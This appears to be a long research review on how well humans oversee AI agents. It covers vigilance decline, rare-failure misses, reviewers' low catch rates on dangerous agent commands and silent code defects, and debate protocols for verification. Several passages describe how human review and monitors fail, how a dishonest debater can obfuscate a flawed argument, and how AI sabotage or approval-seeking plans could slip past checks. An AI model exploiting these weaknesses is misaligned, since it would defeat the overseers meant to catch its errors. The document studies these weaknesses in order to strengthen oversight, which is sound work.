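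Reviewing an AI agent is probably a memory task, since the reviewer compares each action with a remembered purpose. The reviewer also judges symbols rather than lights or tones. Only eight of See's 138 conditions combined these two features, so the old experiments offer little evidence about the conditions most relevant here.

### Three explanations of the decline

Psychologists traditionally blamed boredom, reasoning that when too little happens, arousal falls and the mind wanders. The opposite explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource. In support, Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people doing the task rated its mental workload as high on a NASA questionnaire. In a third group of theories, the resource remains but control of attention shifts. In one version, people gradually become less able to keep their attention off their own thoughts. In another, the opportunity-cost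 account, they keep weighing the value of watching against that of thinking about something else.

The three explanations make different predictions. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) expect depletion to hurt performance most when items come quickly and boredom to hurt it most when they come slowly. If people are reallocating attention, one task should get worse while another holds steady or improves. Rann and Almor had 123 people detect targets while they did a driving task for about 12 minutes. Performance started to decline at different times on different measures, especially when targets came quickly. The researchers concluded that all three explanations had some support.

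Simple depletion doesn't easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, because a message can't restore a depleted resource, though the call may have worked as a short break. Recent experiments on motivation also count against that theory. In their September 2026 editorial, *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek describe studies by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues in which greater interest and motivation reduced both the decline and mind-wandering. The editorial still favours no single theory and expects progress from models that combine several. Klein and Feltmate likewise think each explanation has some truth in it.

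This leaves the designer of a review job with conflicting advice. Overloaded reviewers need fewer items or a slower pace, but a slower pace will make things worse if reviewers are bored.

### Rare failures

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, regardless of how long they have been watching. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who almost never find a target learn that "nothing here" is nearly always right, so they stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one.

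When failures are rare, people can miss more of them the longer they watch. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021), people watched coloured dots move towards an object at the centre of the screen and pressed a button if a dot failed to turn away. Each condition took about half an hour. When half of the relevant dots were faulty, people missed 29% of them in the first two minutes or so and later settled at about 17%. When 6% were faulty, people missed 40% at first and up to 76% in the last block. The figures for the 6% condition are imprecise because each block contained only two faulty dots, but the difference between the conditions was clear from the fourth block onwards.

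Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of a machine's defects as the machine becomes more reliable. If Wolfe's figures held for a review queue, a reviewer would miss 16 defects per 1,000 items from a machine with defects in 10% of its items, and three per 1,000 from a machine with defects in 1%. The second machine is still much safer, but although it makes only a tenth as many mistakes, about a fifth as many get past the reviewer.

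### Automation that fails predictably often

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied people supervising an automated monitor. Over four half-hour sessions in a simple flight simulation, volunteers had to steer, manage fuel and monitor the engine gauges. Software detected and corrected gauge faults, and the volunteers had to catch any it missed. For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or nine of every 16 faults caught. For the other group, it switched between these rates every ten minutes.

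People with the variable software caught about 82% of the faults the software missed, while people with the constant software caught about 33%. People seem to decide how closely to watch a machine from its recent behaviour, and to stop reassessing when that behaviour is steady. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught the software's failures well in both conditions, so the neglect depended on having other work.

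This is bad news for reviewers of AI agents, who usually have other work, since the agent is supposed to free them for it. It would be perverse to make software less reliable on purpose to keep people awake. The experiment does suggest, however, that a supervisor with one job is worth more than a supervisor with three. (Complacency of this kind overlaps with automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, and supervisors may also lose the skill to judge what they see.)

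### The laboratory and the job

These experiments arguably don't resemble real jobs, since volunteers watch a dull display for an hour or two with little practice and nothing at stake. Teichner suspected that inadequate practice and fading motivation had badly confounded the results, and Rann and Almor doubt that findings from single tasks apply to work in which people do several things at once.

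Experiments with more realistic displays support the objection. In *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, a programme led by Jack Adams, people spent two and a half to three hours watching displays like those in semi-automatic systems, with many sources and with signals made of letters and numbers. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the displays had six to 36 sources and that performance declined little or not at all over time.

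But the people in these experiments still missed many signals, even though they did so at a steady rate. The radar crews who prompted the research were also doing a real job with a great deal at stake. And in many real jobs failures are much rarer than one in 150, so the low-prevalence effect should be stronger there than in the laboratory. The objection therefore refutes the claim that every watcher gets steadily worse, but not the claim that watchers miss a lot.

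### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic has tested people on a task closer to reviewing AI agents. Its August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, concerns the company's programming agent. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before taking an action. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that judges whether an action is safe) allows or blocks the action.

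Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even when a tester approved it.

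| Who stopped the dangerous command | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only the classifier | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers caught 143 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

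Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or more careless to begin with. The decline looks like the one Mackworth found, but steeper. The low starting rate matters more than the decline, because testers would still have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands if they had all stayed as alert as they were in the opening minutes.

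Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. This contrast fits the low-prevalence effect, since users who often find a reason to object keep looking for one. There are other possible reasons for it. Most prompts concern harmless, routine commands, so a high approval rate is not wrong in itself. A plan gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one just because they want something else. Still, the 97% probably includes a good deal of rubber-stamping. Users also start 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, which at least makes the delegation open.

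There are several reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Anthropic sells the agent, was announcing auto mode as the new default, and says the mode lets the agent work longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a professional guarding a company's database would probably do better. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. A fair comparison would also include the share of harmless commands each side stopped, which the announcement does not give. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which suggests the classifier is not blocking everything.

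Without a false-alarm rate, we also can't tell whether testers failed to see the danger or were reluctant to object. As a rough estimate, if they rejected harmless prompts 3% of the time, as often as ordinary users reject prompts in general, they would have both poor sensitivity (d′ of about 0.8) and a very strict criterion for objecting (c of about 1.5). Someone who clicked without reading would produce much the same figures.

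Answering prompts also differs from watching a pointer. The testers had to respond to each prompt, and the agent waited for them. In Mackworth's test, people did nothing for minutes on end and had no second chance to catch a signal they missed. Being in the loop should have made the testers more attentive than a watcher on the loop. The study did not compare the two, but it shows that people who are required to click may still not pay attention.

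### Breaks, feedback and planted failures

The oldest evidence is for rest. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and the slowing of responses. Rotating people between watching and other work should help for the same reason, although the evidence is less direct. Half of the decline comes within 15 minutes, so a half-hour turn is already rather long. But rest can only restore watchers to their starting level, which for Anthropic's testers would have meant catching 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 5%.

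Feedback does more than rest because it can raise performance as well as slow its decline. In one experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did an 18-minute detection task with or without regular reports on their performance. Those who got reports had higher sensitivity throughout, and their sensitivity fell by 0.40 standardised units between the first block and the last, compared with 1.09 for those who got none. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, found other studies in which the benefit lasted into a later session without feedback. They also review caffeine, chewing gum, music and electrical brain stimulation, for which the results conflict.

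Experimenters can give people immediate feedback because they know which items are targets, but in real work nobody knows this in advance. Planting known failures makes feedback possible. Airport scanners, for example, insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and then show screeners whether they caught them. Planting failures also makes targets less rare. If one item in 1,000 is defective and a manager adds 20 defective items to every 1,000, a reviewer sees a defect about every 50 items and has 2% more work.

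The older experiments give some reason to think that planting failures works. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals more accurately when signals are more frequent, and that people trained with frequent signals still do better after signals become rare. But the signals in those experiments were lights and tones, and reviewers may learn to recognise planted failures, or get better only at the kinds that somebody thought to plant. If the method works by loosening the criterion, it also brings back false alarms. In the example above, the three extra defects came with 90 false alarms.

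Planting failures measures reviewers' attention, whether or not it improves it. Anthropic's tester study in effect planted one failure per person. Suppose that reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted defects and also find six real ones. They are catching about 60%, so there were probably ten real defects and four got through. With only 20 planted defects, the catch rate is uncertain, and the number that got through could plausibly be from two to nine. The estimate also assumes that real defects are as easy to spot as planted ones, which is optimistic for silent defects.

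## Why reviewers defer to plausible output and lose the skill to judge it

Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time has to know what a mistake looks like. People learn this mostly by doing the work themselves, and automation takes that work away. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong.

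### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation weakens the abilities needed for both tasks.

Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After monitoring for a long time, a practised operator may have lost this skill, but still has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and the job needs more skill than usual.

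The operator must also work out what has gone wrong. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, so Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

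Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time and must decide with very little information.

Even an alert operator can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster and takes more factors into account than the operator does. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose decision should win when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise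 on a real fault.

Someone reviewing an AI agent's code is in a somewhat better position than her plant operator, because the code doesn't change while the reviewer reads it and fixing it doesn't require manual skill. Her points about knowledge and awareness carry over more easily, because a reviewer who didn't write a program has to figure out how it works before judging it.

### Deferring, neglecting and losing track

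Researchers distinguish three ways people fail when they work with automation. One is automation bias, the tendency to defer to the machine. In simulated flight tasks, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that people missed events when an automated aid failed to report them, and followed its wrong advice even when their instruments contradicted it.

Complacency means watching a machine too little because it has been working well. People did this with steadily reliable software in a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Parasuraman and Riley later defined "misuse" of automation as relying on it too much, and included both failures of monitoring and biased decisions.

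The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform badly when they have to take over from an automated system. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend decisions. After the program failed, people were slower to decide, and this delay was associated with poor situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening around them. They lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the task. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from actively working through the information to passively receiving it.

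Complacency and being out of the loop need different remedies. More attention should reduce complacency, but an operator who watches every screen can still be out of the loop because they made none of the decisions that led to the current state.

Drivers of partly automated cars face the out-of-the-loop problem within seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs five seconds to respond travels about 150 metres in that time. In simulators, drivers usually get their hands on the wheel within a few seconds, but they need longer to understand the traffic and steer steadily. Boredom probably adds to the delay. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes a simulator study in which people who monitored a self-driving car reported more mind-wandering by the end and tended to react more slowly to sounds.

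### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should improve normal operation but make failures harder to handle. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked machines that only gather information as the least automated, followed by those that also analyse it, and then those that choose an action or carry it out.

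They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two rankings are unrelated. More automation correlated with better routine performance (0.51) and worse performance when people had to take over after a failure (−0.34). The harm seemed most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. This matters for AI agents because they are built to choose actions.

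The evidence comes mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four show little sign of the trade-off. Air traffic controllers, for instance, did equally well on every measure at each degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. More automation did not change the operators' routine performance or workload, and it improved their situation awareness.

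Wickens (2017), one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, defended the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He thought designers could still use it if researchers simplified some parts and elaborated others. The objection does weaken the case for applying the meta-analysis's averages to experts, but a handful of experiments with professionals can't show that experts are immune. Many people who now supervise AI agents have had little training in supervising anything, so the students may be a closer match for them than nuclear operators are.

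### Code that looks fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice plausible mistakes by an AI agent. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks in two, and code that failed the checks in the other two, with a comment explaining why. The researchers varied the order and told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functions.

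One task was to add up a gym member's charges and refunds. The defective code ignored refunds, so a member whose charge was fully refunded still appeared to owe money. Anyone who tested a charge with an equal refund would see that the total wasn't zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. There is no comparable rate for the visible failures. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants identified those readily, but participants also had to pass the checks before submitting their work. The visible defects were cruder too, such as a function that returned nothing. The experiment therefore can't show how much a warning alone would have helped.

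Participants had tried to check their work. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the compulsory check.

| How far the participant got with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
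| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful tasks, participants produced no evidence that could have exposed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. One participant ran the available tests and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

Participants' confidence gave almost no sign that they had missed a defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them which work needed a second look. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left a silent defect in place. In a task about merging class times, only one of 12 people fixed the defect, yet average confidence was 4.08. In a task about merging tags, six of 12 succeeded and average confidence was 3.83.

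Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that difference is presumably time spent repairing the code, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have led them to the defects they missed.

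Better programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This supports Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs to know the job itself, and suggests that practice at using the machine is a poor substitute.

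A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

The experiment probably overstates how often people would let defects through at work. Half of the programs that passed the checks at first contained a silent defect, far more than most users would have reason to expect. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. The catch rate also depended heavily on which defects the researchers chose, ranging from 8% to 75% across the six tasks.

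### The shortcuts developers take

Experienced developers use some of the same methods at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most of the 17 used agents every day. The developers put a lot of effort into preparing the work but rarely watched the agent while it worked. To prepare, they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and broke large jobs into small ones.

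Afterwards they relied on four shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. In areas they didn't know, they trusted the agent. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, though he added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

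These shortcuts let silent defects through, because a plan can be sound when the code is not, and tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. But the developers had practical reasons for taking them. Each time an agent revised its code, they felt they had to review all of it again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. One developer spent a long time changing a font size because he hadn't written the code and wasn't familiar with it. Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

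Some of the developers interviewed let an agent run freely on a prototype, while one who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. The interviews can't show how many defects got through under either approach. They are more than a year old, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Longer tasks would leave more to review at the end.

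### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who use AI agents get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and doing the work themselves, and so become worse at catching the agents' mistakes. Newcomers may never learn to catch them.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this deference could affect the way AI systems are trained. Developers train many AI systems on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, training will favour such plans, which then get even less scrutiny. This mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it in any deployed agent.

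The evidence cited for the loss of skill is mixed. It includes studies of deskilling, developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay writers had handed over the writing, so their results concern using AI rather than supervising it. Weaker connectivity during an easier task also doesn't necessarily mean that they lost any ability.

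Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested for loss of skill more directly, among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without AI before its introduction with examinations done without it afterwards. The doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients in the later examinations, which is the kind of decline Bainbridge predicted. But the study had no control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. The study also measured how well doctors searched unaided, whereas a reviewer of AI output has to judge what the machine has already found.

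There is reasonable evidence that people can lose skill at a task when a machine helps them with it, and good evidence that less skilled reviewers miss more. None of these studies followed the same reviewers for months to see whether supervising agents made them worse at supervising, so the claim that it does is an extrapolation from those two findings.

Some of the evidence in *Looks Fine to Me* points the other way. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in a first round of three tasks, then saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51%. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Some had learned to expect a trap, and an hour in a laboratory cannot show how a year of approving code affects someone. Still, supervising with feedback made these participants better at it, which fits Bainbridge's premise that knowledge grows through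 use and feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it would rule adaptation out only if reviewers got no feedback. Feedback may often be missing for silent defects, since a reviewer who approves one might not hear about it for months, if ever.

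### When less checking is sensible

People may check less because the system has been reliable. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several said they decided how closely to check based on the stakes, the time available and how well the system had done so far. They knew they were checking less, and it saved them time. It is clearly rational to check less than everything, and how much less depends on the effort checking takes and the harm an error would do.

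A user still has to know what a passed check means. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 80 are correct, ten fail the automatic checks and ten have defects that the checks miss. A random program has a 20% chance of being wrong. After the checks remove the ten failures, ten of the remaining 90 programs are wrong, or 11%. Running the same checks again doesn't lower this figure, because they miss the same defects. A new test that catches half of those defects lowers it to 6%.

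A reviewer who knows that a program has about an 11% chance of being wrong and accepts it for a prototype has calibrated trust. A reviewer who accepts the same program believing the risk is close to zero is showing bias. Both approvals look the same in the log, so an observer would have to ask both reviewers how likely each program is to be wrong, then compare their answers with the results on programs whose defects are known. If a reviewer is calibrated, about 90% of the programs they rate as 90% likely to be correct should be correct.

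The observer could also see whether reviewers check more carefully when they should. Calibrated reviewers look harder when an error would do more damage, when the machine has a poor record on that kind of task, and when the available tests don't cover an important requirement. When they don't know the subject, they look harder or ask someone else. The developers who habitually trust an agent in unfamiliar areas do the opposite, because they trust it most where they are least able to judge its work.

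## When checking is cheaper than producing, in theory

People can sometimes check work that they could not have done themselves. Anyone who can count to nine can check a finished sudoku, however hard the puzzle was. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Solving the puzzle may take an hour of false starts, while checking the solution takes a minute or two.

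Factoring a number is also harder than checking its factors. To find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, a person could divide it by each prime in turn and would succeed at the 23rd, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the extreme example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. A computer can check them against their product in a split second, but finding them from the product alone is practically impossible.

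Cook concludes that an unreliable AI generator is tolerable when its answers are quick to check. If a machine gets the right answer one time in 50 and each check takes a second, the user spends about 50 seconds checking on average and accepts no wrong answers.

### Certificates

Computer scientists put problems of this kind in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a fast program can check. In symbols, a case x is a "yes" exactly when

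there is a short w for which V(x, w) = 1

where V is the checking program and w the certificate. "Short" and "fast" mean that the length and the running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. If x is an unfinished sudoku and the question is whether it has a solution, w is the completed grid.

NP includes the class P, which contains the questions that a fast program can answer without a certificate. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP lie outside P, which would make them quick to check and slow to solve, but nobody has proved this. Even if they are right, it would not follow that checking is easier than producing in general, because NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

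The certificate also has to reach the reviewer. Anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. If the primes are large, someone who receives only the product has no known practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but the person who made it could prove it by sharing them. A reviewer who gets a program from an AI agent without tests or an explanation is in a similar position.

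### Where certificates run out

Suppose a dispatcher asks whether any delivery round is shorter than 500 kilometres. If one exists, the route itself is the certificate. If none exists, nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove it. A planner who wants to confirm that no better plan exists has the same problem.

Similarly, a single failing input proves that a program has a bug, but proving that it has none means covering every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 585 years. Some claims of absence are easier to check. A prime number has no smaller factors other than 1, and computers can quickly test whether even an enormous number is prime. A mathematical proof can also cover all of a program's inputs at once, if somebody can find one.

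Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, sets a harder limit. No single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, such as ever printing "yes", unless all programs have that property or none do. The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no method can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. If a perfect detector of programs that print "yes" existed, someone could take any program, silence its output and add an instruction to print "yes" when it finishes. The detector would then reveal whether the original program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

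The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program. A program that never loops or calls itself obviously stops, and a reviewer can send back anything too tangled to judge. Reviewers therefore have a much easier task when they are allowed to insist on simple, well-documented work than when they must rule on whatever they receive. But insisting on this means rejecting any correct work that nobody can put into a checkable form.

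A certificate doesn't help when nobody has specified what was wanted. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) gives the example of a person shopping for the refrigerator that best serves their long-term values. Even if an AI formally proved that one refrigerator was best, the shopper could not tell whether the proof started from the right assumptions about those values, and more computing power would not help.

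### Checking by asking questions

An interactive proof replaces the fixed certificate with questions and answers. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to them, and a prover claims that the colours differ. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see the colours can always answer correctly. If the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 answers in a row right.

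In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that a fast verifier can use such questioning to check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The result applies only to problems with a precise mathematical definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that it fails when the check depends on human judgment, which the verifier can consult but can't write down as a formula. The paper gets around this by making two provers compete.

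*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a competition between two AI systems. Each answers a question, and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, one too many. She must also say how many are below 500,000. If she correctly answers 41,538, her count for the upper half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in two, Bob again points to the part with the false count, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks some addition and tests whether that number is prime.

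The judge can stay out of the details because Bob has a reason to find the mistake. Debate can also test some claims that something doesn't exist. If Alice proposes a plan and says none is better, Bob wins by naming a better one. If he doesn't, that is evidence that no better plan exists, provided he is good at finding plans and really tried. In theory, a debate with enough rounds can settle any problem in PSPACE. But the proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies a reliable procedure. Irving and his co-authors call the result an analogy and worry that human judges may cling to false statements they already believe.

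### What the judge has to read

In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's "doubly-efficient" version of debate, the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. It does only a moderate amount of work, even against an opponent whose computing power is unlimited. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the task. A person rating a contract written by an AI would see a few sentences, whether the contract was ten pages long or 1,000. This works only if the debaters can write out a complete argument that a careful person could check in full, given enough time.

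The human judgments also serve to train the system. After training, it answers without a person, and users trust its output unless the opposing model points out a flaw. So the arrangement reduces the human workload partly by moving it into the training period.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge would have to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob either accepts it or points to one faulty step. If the computation is a circuit of s simple logic gates, the judge reads at most

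log₂(s) + 3

bits: log₂(s) to learn which gate Bob means, one for its output and two for its inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds one. Here too the debaters are all-powerful, and the judge already knows what each gate should do. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, since a reviewer may need an hour of background reading to understand the one disputed line.

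### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob can point to the faulty step only if he can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a dishonest Alice can exploit this, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, Alice might claim that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that she is lying, but to show where, Bob would have to factor the number, which he can't do. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it again, and he will almost certainly end up at a number where she is right. Barnes reported in 2020 that arguments like this arose naturally in experiments, so the problem isn't confined to number theory.

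Their remedy changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then choose a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimate was in the direction she named.

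Suppose that one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice loses, because she can do no better than pick a subclaim at random. It will probably be true, so Bob's estimate will be off by one percentage point and she will earn almost nothing.

An honest Alice can lose in the same way if her argument is delicate. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires "stability", meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a modest number. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100. The protocol may reject such a proof even if it is correct, and long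 chains of necessary steps are common in mathematics and software.

The theory is also young. The main theorem in an early version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the mistake. Even in the corrected version, the reward guaranteed to an honest prover shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. With ρ at 4 and five levels of subclaims, it is 1/4,096 of the largest reward available in the final round, which would probably be a weak signal to train on.

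These proofs concern idealised games. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what else would have to hold before anyone could rely on debate to keep an AI that does research from sabotaging its employer's work. The system must have learned to play the game well, playing well must mean that it is mostly honest, it must stay about as honest once in use, and its setting must tolerate some errors. The proofs mainly support the second condition. The rest needs experiments, including tests of whether AI reviewers help real judges.

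### Wei and Wentworth

People who work on AI disagree about how much real work is like a sudoku, easier to check than to do. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A system in training can try many answers and learn to favour the ones that score well on the check. This works best when everyone agrees on what makes an answer good, and when the check takes seconds, handles many answers at once, tracks quality closely and can rank good answers against each other. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with these properties within a few years.

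Checking an answer isn't always quicker than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second that would take years to test. But people can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes any number of maths answers easy to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for programs.

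Wei seems to overstate how easily a layperson can check a website. He writes that a site like Instagram takes engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not that the site stores passwords without protection, so the quick check covers only the visible part of what the owner wanted.

John Wentworth, who supplied the refrigerator example, thinks this is the normal case. He writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought the object, so the maker had no reason to fix them. He expects the same when people delegate research to AI. In another of his examples, a product fails if any one of 100 workers makes a mistake, so even after a failure nobody can easily tell whose part was faulty.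 He also considers code from a contractor. Software can prove that code meets a formal specification, but he says writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code.

Wentworth presented this as his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate. Several replies objected that he had attacked the claim that checking is easy, when delegation only requires checking to be easier than producing. A buyer can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make one, and a hidden flaw in a refrigerator isn't a reason to build one at home.

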